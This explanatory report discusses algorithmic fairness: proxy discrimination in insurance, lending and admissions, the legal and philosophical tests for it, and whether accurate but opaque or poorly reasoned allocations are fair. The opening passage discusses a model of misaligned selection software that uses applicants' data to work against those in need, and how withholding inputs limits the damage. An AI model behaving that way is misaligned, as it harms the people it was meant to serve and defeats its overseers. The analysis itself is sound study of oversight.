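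The choice of inputs matters more. In a district where few people are in need, an agency might give its software eviction notices, which are strong evidence of need when present but weak evidence either way when absent. It might withhold records of savings and property, which misaligned software could use to pick out the wealthiest applicants. Withholding them would also make an aligned system somewhat less accurate.

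The two-district example shows how limited information caps the damage. An adversary who knew everything about the 200 applicants could give all 100 places to people who were not in need. An adversary who knew only their districts could at worst give the places to the district with less need, where 10 people would still qualify. After need moved, the district score produced this same worst result, although a score has no aim.

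The model's misaligned software is much worse than most proxy scores because it uses precise information about who would benefit to work against those people. A proxy score does not take need into account directly, so how closely it tracks need changes with circumstances. Fudenberg and Liang do count training on an imperfect proxy among the causes of misalignment, but they leave partly aligned systems to future work. An office that applies their worst case to an ordinary score will probably be too cautious.

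The model may not be cautious enough in another respect, because it assumes that the organisation knows what share of each group is in need and that its limits on information hold. An agency that still relied on the old shares after the factories opened and closed would have set the wrong number of places for each district. To guarantee that no input singles out the least needy, somebody also has to know roughly how the inputs relate to need, though not how the software combines them.

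The model also has no overall budget, so the organisation can treat as many people in each group as it likes. A real office that gives more places to one district must usually take them from another. The organisation in the model also decides only once. Fudenberg and Liang note that an organisation able to observe results over time could rely on the software a little at first and learn from the results whether it is aligned, at the risk of harming the first people selected.

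## When using a proxy counts as discrimination

An insurer, lender or employer may break the law by using a score even if the score is accurate and reliable. A law against scoring people by sex would achieve little if firms could switch to an attribute that stands in for it. But almost every useful attribute correlates at least slightly with sex or race, so banning every attribute that does would rule out scoring altogether. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore tried to distinguish discriminatory proxies from acceptable ones by asking why each proxy works.

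### Two explanations for the same discount

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men and make fewer claims. If an insurer leaves sex out of its model and has no direct measure of how carefully people drive, the model may use part-time work to predict claims, because more women than men work part-time.

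Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 women, 400 of whom work part-time, and 1,000 men, 100 of whom do. The invented claim rates below fit two explanations. One is that women drive more safely and working hours make no difference. The other is that part-time workers make fewer claims because they commute less, and sex makes no difference among people who work the same hours.

| Claims per 100 drivers | Women drive more safely | Part-timers commute less |
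|---|---|---|
| Women working part-time | 6 | 6.8 |
| Women working full-time | 6 | 8.4 |
| Men working part-time | 10 | 6.8 |
| Men working full-time | 10 | 8.4 |
| **All part-time workers** | **6.8** | **6.8** |
| **All full-time workers** | **8.4** | **8.4** |

An insurer that records only hours and claims sees the last two rows, which are the same under both explanations. Either way it offers part-time workers a discount, and 40 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men get it. To find out which explanation is right, the insurer has to compare part-time and full-time workers of the same sex. The difference in claims between them disappears if women's safer driving explains the pattern, but stays at 1.6 if commuting explains it. Coston's test would give the same result in both cases, because it measures how well a score predicts claims and sex but not why.

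### Prince and Schwarcz: why the proxy is useful

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination by two conditions. A practice that looks neutral must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. An insurer that charges part-time workers less meets both conditions if part-timers are safer drivers only because more of them are women, and women drive more safely. If part-timers are safer because they commute less, the practice fails the second condition, and the harm to men is a side effect.

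Their own example shows that one attribute can be a proxy for one trait but not for another. A life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included genetic risk. So the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not doing so on race, even if most of the people it overcharges are Black, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

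A firm can discriminate by proxy without intending to. In the classic intentional case, redlining, American banks and insurers refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods so that they could exclude Black customers without mentioning race. A machine-learning model can produce a similar result because it searches for whatever predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is virtually inevitable when a forbidden trait carries information that no permitted data capture more directly. Banning the obvious proxies only leads the model to use less obvious ones. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020), a set of slides for insurance legislators, gives the example of shopping at a men's clothing store.

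The problem shrinks when better data exist. An insurer with a device in each car that recorded speed and braking would have little need for sex or a proxy for it. Prince and Schwarcz also discuss a model that isolates the predictive power of the permitted attributes. The insurer would estimate the effect of hours with sex in the model, then set prices using the average value of the sex variable for every customer. If part-timers make fewer claims only because more of them are women, and women drive more safely, hours have no effect of their own and everyone pays a price based on 8 claims per 100 drivers. If part-timers make fewer claims because they commute less, they keep the full discount. However, the insurer must collect data on customers' sex, which it may not use in its prices.

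### Tschantz: seven relations

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares earlier definitions and breaks them down into seven relations between the proxy, the protected attribute and the decision. In the last three, one relation causes another. Tschantz does not discuss part-time work, but the relations that hold in the example are easy to check.

| Relation | Women drive more safely | Part-timers commute less |
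|---|---|---|
| Capacity: the proxy can predict the protected attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Use: the proxy affects the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The model does not use the protected attribute itself | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact: decisions differ by protected attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence: use of the proxy causes that impact | Yes | Yes |
| Substitution: the model uses the proxy because it lacks the protected attribute | Yes | No |
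| Capacity-induced use: the model uses the proxy because it predicts the protected attribute | Yes | No |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition separates the two cases because it corresponds to the last row. Other definitions do not separate them. For example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had a policy of bringing disparate-impact cases only where it found capacity, use and bottom-line impact, and all three are present in both columns.

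Tschantz concludes that no set of these relations is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of the relations hold, as they hold more strongly, and as the decision and the protected attribute become more sensitive. On this view, the insurer discriminates by proxy in the fullest sense if women drive more safely, and in a weaker sense if part-timers commute less.

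Capacity alone is too broad a standard. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a proxy for race. Capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Tschantz then asks which population's correlation should count for software sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta.

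The comparison within each sex also has limits. If every part-time worker were a woman and every full-time worker a man, hours and sex would carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, would give hours a weight of 1 if hours were the only input, and would split that weight equally between hours and sex if it had both. An auditor who started with hours and then added sex would conclude that hours stand in for sex, while one who added them in the opposite order would conclude the reverse. They could determine who was right only by using knowledge of driving.

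### Hellman: when to treat the proxy as the trait

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, thinks that writers on proxies often confuse the descriptive question of how an attribute is connected to a protected trait with the normative question of whether a court or critic should judge a decision based on that attribute as if the decision-maker had used the trait itself. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that the normative question is the one people care about, and that describing the connection is not enough to answer it.

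Hellman sorts the descriptive accounts into three families. Statistical accounts, including Prince and Schwarcz's, are based on correlations. Historical accounts depend on whether past injustice explains the connection, and intentional accounts on whether someone chose the attribute in order to select people with the trait. Each captures some examples and misses others. Intentional accounts, for instance, miss cases where a lender's model may use postcodes without anyone intending to exclude Black borrowers. Hellman argues that postcode would not be a proxy for race on Prince and Schwarcz's account, because it also reflects wealth and income and would still predict repayment in a model that included race. But their definition is less strict than this objection assumes. They require only that the usefulness come "at least in part" from the protected trait, so postcode could still qualify if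 including race weakened its predictive power.

The answer to the normative question depends on what discrimination is. On the reasons view, people discriminate by sex only if they take sex as a reason for their decision. Models don't have reasons, so hardly any machine-learning system would discriminate by proxy. On the causes view, which Hellman holds, a decision discriminates if the trait causes the treatment, even through a proxy. Hellman argues that the law protects certain traits because decisions based on them are especially likely to express contempt. A proxy should therefore count as the trait if its use carries a similar message.

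Under this test, the hiring software that marks down graduates of women's colleges clearly discriminates against women. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. The use of postcodes in lending is less clear. Hellman thinks it plausibly counts as using race, because people remember redlining and that memory affects what the practice expresses.

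Hellman does not apply the test to part-time work, but it seems to imply that neither version of the car insurance example is discrimination. Sex affects who works part-time, so a causal path runs from sex to the premium, but charging full-time workers more hardly expresses contempt for men. The answer might change if an employer refused to promote part-time staff, since many people associate part-time work with mothers.

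| Is the insurer discriminating by proxy? | Women drive more safely | Part-timers commute less |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No |
| Tschantz | Yes, in the fullest sense | To a lesser degree |
| Hellman | Probably not | Probably not |

On Prince and Schwarcz's account, an insurer could use better claims data to settle whether its use of a proxy counts as discrimination, but no amount of data would settle this on Hellman's account, because the answer depends on what people understand the practice to mean.

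### Reasons and effects in the law

One of the two main categories of discrimination in American law is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Under the Constitution, a neutral rule counts as disparate treatment only if officials adopted it because of its effect on a group. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans lifelong preference for state jobs. About 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. The court found no sex discrimination, because the legislature had passed the law despite its effect on women, not because of it.

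Disparate impact concerns effects. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court has allowed workers to challenge neutral employment practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, though an employer can defend a practice by showing a business need for it. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this requirement restrains predictive software much, since a firm can usually show that accurate prediction serves its business. Tschantz cites a stricter proposal by the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, who would make an employer explain why its model predicts job performance, not merely show that it does. By a similar standard, the car insurer could defend its discount if part-timers commute less, but not if part-time hours only indicate that a driver is likely to be a woman.

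A rule based on intention can also reward ignorance. Tschantz describes an argument by Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole about a school that uses a selection method without knowing that it works through race. The school is innocent while it doesn't know, but continuing to use the method after finding out seems no better than having chosen it because it works through race. Grimmelmann and Westreich warn that a test based on what employers know would discourage them from examining their models.

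The law in the United Kingdom and the European Union distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. It requires no intention to discriminate, and the decision-maker generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, but the rule is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues explain that using a proxy counts as direct discrimination if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to the protected trait, as pregnancy does to sex.

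British courts ask whether everyone whom the rule disadvantages has the trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay, so this was direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice applies a somewhat less strict test. It has held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may discriminate directly by religion because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban could also affect people who wear large political signs.

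Part-time work would probably fail both tests. Of the 1,500 full-time workers who pay the higher premium, 600 are women. A claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination, and the insurer could try to justify the discount. Yet the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers may not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims. The insurer might therefore have a defence for using a weak proxy for sex, but not for using sex itself.

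Weerts and colleagues add that several attributes can together form such a link. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, having attended it reveals a person's sex only in combination with being above a certain age. A model with hundreds of inputs could contain many such combinations, and it is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

### Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect

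In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Universities may still consider what an applicant has written about how race affected their life. They may also use neutral criteria, such as family income or whether an applicant's parents went to college. The dispute is over whether a university may choose such a criterion in order to admit more Black and Latino students.

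The ruling itself contains a warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The Justice Department took up the point in a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman quotes. Under this guidance, neutral criteria that function as proxies violate federal law if an institution designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected traits. Hellman takes this to cover a preference for first-generation students that a university adopts to increase racial diversity. The preference also seems to meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition if it disadvantages other racial groups, since its usefulness to the university comes from its racial effect.

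Hellman reaches the opposite conclusion, treating the university's intention as only one cause among others. Hellman argues that a preference for first-generation students is much less likely than a racial preference to express contempt for the people it selects, so it may be a proxy in the descriptive sense without being one that courts should treat as race. Legal scholars disagree on the constitutional question, and Hellman notes that existing law does not settle whether a deliberate choice is enough to turn a neutral criterion into a proxy.

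Decision-makers can also use neutral criteria to exclude people deliberately. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a college that limits the number of East Asian students by penalising applicants who combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering. Because such motives are hard to prove, Fagan would have courts compare the criteria instead. Under this approach, if two models predict equally well, the decision-maker should use the one whose inputs are weaker proxies for a protected trait.

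Fagan illustrates this with a bank that predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Each explains half the variation in defaults until a statistician adds marital status, which explains all of it. If the bank can predict just as well from something unrelated to marital status, it should stop using surname changes and joint accounts. This approach works when both sides accept the aim, as they do with loan repayment. It cannot resolve the admissions dispute, which is over whether a university may pursue a racial mix at all.

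### US rules in late 2026

The federal government has moved away from judging lenders by the effects of their decisions. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible in all contexts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that lenders still may not use proxies intentionally.

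The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits but, in the bureau's reading, does not mention effects. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, according to which courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau also fears that lenders who worry about unequal effects will start to consider race or sex when they design their policies.

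The rule covers only credit. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment, age discrimination at work and housing. An executive order cannot overturn those decisions, but it can lead agencies to stop bringing such cases themselves.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the credit rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states are keeping or extending their own protections. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights law (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rule since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association is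 suing to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

In late 2026, whether the federal government treats the use of a proxy as discrimination therefore depends heavily on intention. A lender does not break the credit rule by using a model that happens to predict default from postcodes, even if postcodes are predictive mainly because they indicate race. But under the Justice Department's guidance, a university that receives federal funds breaks the law if it favours first-generation students in order to admit more Black applicants.

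### The case for putting effects first

Prince and Schwarcz think that the reasons behind a decision are secondary for some laws. A law that forbids insurers to use genetic information, even though this information predicts claims, must be meant to prevent certain outcomes as well as prejudice, such as people with bad test results being unable to find work or cover. Those people are no better off if a model denies them cover because they belong to a Facebook group rather than because of their test results.

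This view may seem inconsistent with defining proxy discrimination by why a proxy works. In the car insurance example, the discount leaves men paying for an average of 8.24 claims per 100 drivers and women for 7.76, whichever explanation is true. Someone who judged only by that gap would treat the two cases alike. Prince and Schwarcz can reply that the law meant to prevent the outcome that open use of sex would produce. If women drive more safely, open use of sex would create a gap of 4 claims, and using hours brings back about an eighth of it. If part-timers commute less, the premiums match what men and women cost to insure, and adding sex to a model that already includes hours would not improve its predictions.

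A more radical argument is that a trait and its proxies may be inseparable. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, holds that some of what a model finds correlated with being Black is part of what being Black socially consists of. Living in a poorer neighbourhood with worse schools would then be part of what race is, rather than a separate fact that accompanies it. If the same is true of sex and part-time work, it makes little sense to hold sex fixed and vary hours, as the comparison within each sex requires. Weerts and colleagues report the reply that such comparisons at least require auditors to state exactly which causes they have in mind.

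Gabbrielle Johnson, another philosopher whom Hellman discusses, gives most weight to history. On Johnson's account, an attribute is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination, even if it no longer correlates with the protected trait. For part-time work, this would shift attention from drivers' claims to why more women than men work part-time.

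Relying on effects alone is difficult because unequal effects are nearly everywhere. According to Weerts and colleagues, if the outcome is associated with a protected trait, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. Tschantz warns that a ban on every such proxy would rule out almost all classification. Laws based on effects therefore let the decision-maker offer a justification, so the reasons for using a proxy still matter. An insurer that defends its discount by showing that part-time workers commute less is explaining why its proxy works.

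## Whether a correct allocation is fair if its reasons are wrong

An agency can obey discrimination law and give most of its places to people in need, yet choose them by a proxy that is weak evidence of any one person's need. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone then has grounds for complaint.

In the two-district example, Ana and Ben are both in need. Ana lives in the north and gets a place, while Ben lives in the south and does not. Assume the districts have the same mix of ages, sexes and races, so the district score is not a proxy for a protected attribute. Ana has what she should have, although the agency never looked at her circumstances, but the same rule refused Ben, whose need is just as great.

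The district score and the interviews each give 90 of the 100 places to people in need, but they divide the chances differently. With the district score, Ana is certain of a place and Ben has no chance. With the interviews, Ana and Ben each have a 90 per cent chance, because the caseworkers are equally accurate in both districts.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to achieve it. When two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so that each gets at least half by their own estimate. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no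 set of rules guarantees that. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the result is fair if people followed a fair procedure. A lottery is the usual example.

Allocation by need is normally a case of imperfect procedural justice. If 150 equally needy people applied for 100 places, choosing among them would be a case of pure procedural justice, and a lottery would be fair.

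If a procedure is only a means to the right result, the agency should use whichever procedure comes closest to that result, and the district score and the interviews come equally close. But people expect more from a trial than a correct verdict. A guilty defendant can still object if a court convicts them by tossing a coin. It is less clear that an applicant for aid can make the same objection.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

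A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, and a justifying reason is what makes the act right. A doctor might prescribe the best drug for a patient only because its maker pays a commission. The commission is the motivating reason, and the drug's benefit to the patient is the justifying one.

The distinction is harder to apply to software. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) doubts that an algorithm has motivating reasons and suggests asking what causes or explains its output. In those terms, Ana's and Ben's addresses explain why she got a place and he was refused, but their needs justify only her result.

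### Is a sound justification enough?

Some philosophers hold that a decision-maker owes people the reasons that justify a decision, but not an account of how the software reached it. Pointing to the software's record of accuracy is not enough either. A prisoner who hears that a very reliable psychiatrist has predicted that they will commit further crimes will still want to know what makes them dangerous.

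Defenders of this view imagine a system in which an opaque model recommends a decision and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, then writes an argument for it. The argument need not match how the first model reached its answer. A person reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

In one of their examples, a man with late-stage cancer has to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably ruin his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and social life. His doctor overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. The software recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. If he learns only that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation, he may reject it and choose chemotherapy, which suits him less. An argument about food would help him see why palliative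 care is better for him. It would also protect another patient of the same ethnicity who does not care much about food, because that patient would notice that the argument was false.

The same philosophers discuss the hospital product that predicted spending. Knowing that it ranks patients by expected cost is not enough to judge whether it chooses the right ones, because that depends on what the places in the programme are for. If places should go to the sickest, the product makes wrong decisions about Black patients. If they should go to those who would benefit most, expected cost could be a good proxy, provided that people who use less care would also benefit less from the programme. That condition is doubtful, since some Black patients probably used less care because they had trouble getting to it, and the programme might help them more than most. Knowing what the product predicted also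 helped people repair it, since the remedy was to have it predict something else.

Critics question whether an argument should count for anything against a good record. Suppose system A is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, while system B is right 80 per cent of the time and gives reasons. When the two disagree, it seems sensible to trust A. Defenders reply that this depends on B's reasons. If they include decisive evidence against A's answer, A is probably wrong in this case, despite its record.

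B's argument would have to be very good. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the two systems make their errors independently, they disagree in 206 of every 1,000 cases. A is right in 198 of those and B in the other 8. A reader should side with B only if an argument that convincing is at least 25 times as likely to appear when B is right as when B is wrong. Decisive evidence meets that standard, but fluent writing does not, as the contradictory loan explanations described earlier show.

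Defenders accept that bad arguments will mislead some readers. They answer that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false fact or a faulty step, and that people find mistakes in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own. They also want the software to be reliable, so that it seldom produces an argument for a wrong decision.

Justifications can also be reasonable individually but inconsistent with one another. Suppose a bank's software refuses a southern applicant with a credit score of 680 because the score is below 720, while it accepts northerners with scores as low as 660. Either threshold might be sensible, so a banker who sees one case at a time wouldn't notice the inconsistency. Defenders conclude that the bank should regularly compare its justifications across cases, but they don't think it needs to look inside the model.

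Suppose the software states a threshold of 700 for everyone but actually requires 710 from southerners, and no southerner with a score between 700 and 710 ever applies. Defenders would still call the bank's procedure fair despite this hidden bias, because the banker makes the same decisions for the same stated reasons as a fair banker without software would. This makes fairness depend on who happens to apply, which may seem odd. They reply that if the software did refuse a southerner with a score of 705, the banker would see that the stated reason did not fit and could overrule it, though this works only if the banker checks.

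On this view, Ana has no complaint if the agency can show that she is in need. But the only fact about her in the district score is her address, so somebody has to find out about her income or her lost job. Refusing Ben fails the test, because no sound argument could show that he needs help less than the ten northerners who got places without being in need. But an agency with enough facts to test every justification could use them to choose the recipients, and would not need the score. The view is easier to apply in a hospital, where doctors already have most of the relevant facts.

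### The case for an explainable process

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that fairness requires a process that people can explain. They are responding to the philosopher Alex John London, who, like the reliabilists, holds that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Rueda and colleagues agree that accuracy leads to better use of scarce resources. But a hospital that gives a liver to one patient denies it to others, who may die, whereas a patient who takes a drug that nobody fully understands deprives no one else.

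Their main example is the liver transplant. For about two decades, most countries gave priority to the patients most likely to die soon, using a formula based on three blood measurements. The British score is more complex, but people can still examine the weight of each fact it uses. Neural networks could predict more accurately how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient, but people cannot directly see how much each fact contributed to the prediction. Feature attribution can estimate this, with the weaknesses described earlier. Even if developers leave out a patient's home, occupation, sex and ethnicity, a network may still infer them from combinations of clinical facts. One of these characteristics could then determine who gets a liver without anyone knowing.

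Rueda and colleagues think patients who lose out are entitled to ask on what basis the hospital decided, and that somebody must be able to answer for the decision. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, and a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it. Ana's place is the same culmination outcome whether the agency used her address or an interview, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

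Rueda and colleagues accept opaque software in some cases. If a hospital has three livers and only three compatible patients, it can use an opaque model to match them, because nobody goes without. They also see little problem with using one to decide the order in which patients get intensive care beds, provided that everyone eventually gets one. That example is less convincing, since a patient who waits may deteriorate. They ask for more caution when a hospital must refuse some patients. Even if nobody can explain an individual prediction, the hospital can explain why it adopted the software, what the developers did to avoid bias and which ethical criteria guided the allocation.

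The district score shows that an explainable process can still be a poor one. It has a single input, so the agency can tell Ben why he got nothing. The explanation gives him something to object to, but it does not make the refusal fair. Rueda and colleagues list place of residence among the facts that should not affect who gets a liver. If the same is true of aid, Ana's acceptance and Ben's refusal are both based on an irrelevant fact, although only Ben has a motive to appeal.

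The two views differ most over an accurate but opaque model for allocating livers whose choices are justified afterwards with sound arguments. People who think a justification is enough would accept the model. Rueda and colleagues' reasoning implies that a patient whom the model ranked low could still ask whether their address was the reason, which the argument would not show.

### Arbitrary criteria in one office and in every office

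Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider whether employers and lenders wrong people by using arbitrary criteria, such as interviewing only candidates who wear purple shoelaces. They call a criterion arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's aims badly, not if it is unpredictable or unbound by rules, since software follows rules. A lender that turns away good borrowers because of a quirk in its data loses money. But the borrowers have no right to have the lender pursue profit efficiently, so the lender does not wrong them just by relying on the quirk.

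Creel and Hellman allow some exceptions. An employer that has announced its criteria may owe it to applicants to use them, and criminal courts have a special duty to be accurate. They do not think the principle of treating like cases alike changes the answer. If an employer that wants good widget makers accepts Jane but not the equally skilled Joe, its method is worse than it could be at finding them. To Creel and Hellman, objecting to this is the same complaint about inefficiency, and they reject it for the same reason.

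By their definition, the district score may not even be arbitrary. It finds as many people in need as the interviews do and costs less. The mistake about Ben does not show otherwise, since every method makes mistakes. A critic would have to show that another method serves the agency's aims better overall.

Unlike a lender, an aid agency plausibly has a duty to serve people in need. Creel and Hellman accept that someone who fails in such a duty acts wrongly, although the wrong is then the broken duty and not the arbitrariness. Ben can say that the agency gave his need no chance to count, but Ana has received what it owed her.

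Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers or lenders use the same criterion. They report that more than a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same provider's software to screen candidates. Separate systems can also share mistakes if developers train them on the same data. Medical deep learning models, for instance, have been trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. Someone refused by one lender can normally try another, but that does not help if every lender's software makes the same mistake. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification. There is no such justification if the criterion is arbitrary, and even a useful criterion may not be useful enough to justify the harm.

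They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform by choosing at random among models that perform about equally well. Suppose five aid agencies all use the district score, so all five refuse Ben. If each agency instead tosses a coin to choose between the district score and the interviews, it still gives an average of 90 places to people in need. Ben's chance with each agency rises from 0 to 45 per cent, and his chance of at least one place is about 95 per cent if the agencies decide independently. Ana's chance with each agency falls only from 100 to 95 per cent. Choosing at random doesn't help a person whom every available model misjudges.

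### Fair predictions and fair decisions

The complaints so far concern both a prediction and what an office does with it. Hedden argues that a prediction can be fair even if the decision based on it is not.

In Hedden's main example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm predicts heads if the number on the label is above 0.5. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, ten people in each room have coins that land heads. The algorithm wrongly predicts tails for one of those ten people in room A and four of the ten in room B. Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly, because their coins are harder to predict.

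Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair. Hedden examines eleven statistical tests of fairness and finds that only calibration, under which a given score means the same probability for every group, might be required. Hedden adds that calibration is probably not enough, and that fairness may also depend on how the algorithm works internally.

A variation on the example resembles the district score. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in one room has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and each coin in the other has a 30 per cent chance. A calibrated prediction has to use the room. Hedden sees this as a reason to look for more information, but would rather allow the use of group membership than give up calibration if none is available. In the same way, 90 and 10 per cent are the right probabilities of need for someone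 who knows only an applicant's district. The district score may then be a fair prediction if the agency can learn nothing else, but it is harder to defend if the agency could have held interviews.

If the prediction is fair, Ben's complaint must be about something else. Hedden suggests that unfairness may lie in society's background conditions or in how people act on a prediction, and that changing those may be the best remedy. The agency could keep the district score but set aside ten places for applicants who appeal. It would give the other 90 places to randomly chosen northerners, of whom 81 would be in need on average, leaving nine northerners and ten southerners in need without a place. If all 19 appealed and the agency judged every appeal correctly, it would draw lots for the ten places.

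| Method | Places that reach people in need | Ana's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| District score | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Interviews | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Coin toss between district score and interviews | 90 | 95% | 45% |
| District score, with ten places for appeals | 91 | 95% | 53% |

The last four methods reach nearly the same number of needy people, so anyone who thinks one of them is fairer must care about how they divide the chances or treat applicants.

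*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2026) treats the lack of explanations and appeals as one of the main causes of harm from automated decisions. In the Netherlands, officials used software to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan also thinks that researchers have concentrated too much on comparisons between groups. People can object that an institution treated them worse than others, or that it failed to give anyone what it owed. The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry includes both kinds of complaint, and treats the question of whether the second concerns fairness or justice as a dispute about words.

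Hiring software illustrates the second kind. Some products score recorded video interviews, and journalists found that one gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. He argues that even if such a product treated all groups alike, it would demean candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess what will raise their scores.

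Creel and Hellman would not think it wrong for a single employer to use a pointless criterion, but Narayanan's objection applies even to the candidates who get the job. Ana could make at most a weaker version of that objection, since she only had to give her address. She could say that the agency helped her without considering her case, which would violate the duties of consideration that Behrends, Basl and Grant describe.

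### What people prefer

Rueda and colleagues cite two studies of public attitudes to such systems. Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted AI to be both accurate and understandable, but tended to favor accuracy when they had to choose between the two in high-stakes cases such as allocating scarce treatments. Van der Veer and colleagues put similar choices to citizens' juries. Most jurors preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, but valued explanation more in other settings, such as criminal justice.

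These results count somewhat against making explanation a strict requirement in medicine. But participants were choosing between accuracy and explanation, and a system that people can explain may still rely on an irrelevant fact, as the district score does. Rueda and colleagues use the studies to judge what the public will trust, and do not think a majority can settle the ethical question.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, an experiment from November 2026, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues separated answers from reasons more directly. They asked 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants said which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

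| What the adviser shared with the participant | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Reasons only (it recommended the opposite decision) | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | 31% |
| Decision only | 29% |

The first adviser might tell a participant who cared more about friends than achievement that staying at home would help the friendship last by avoiding overstretching. The third would recommend the party because attending would strengthen the participant's reputation.

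Good reasons seem to have attracted people mainly when they came with an unexpected answer. The two advisers that recommended the favoured decision did about equally well, and the small difference between them could be chance, so the results don't show that people care more about right reasons than right answers. Park and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to hear an alternative argued in terms they cared about.

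The preference did not last when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. The adviser that shared both decision and reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only reasons, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They declined all three in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about who should draft a message, and 38 per cent about who should act for them.

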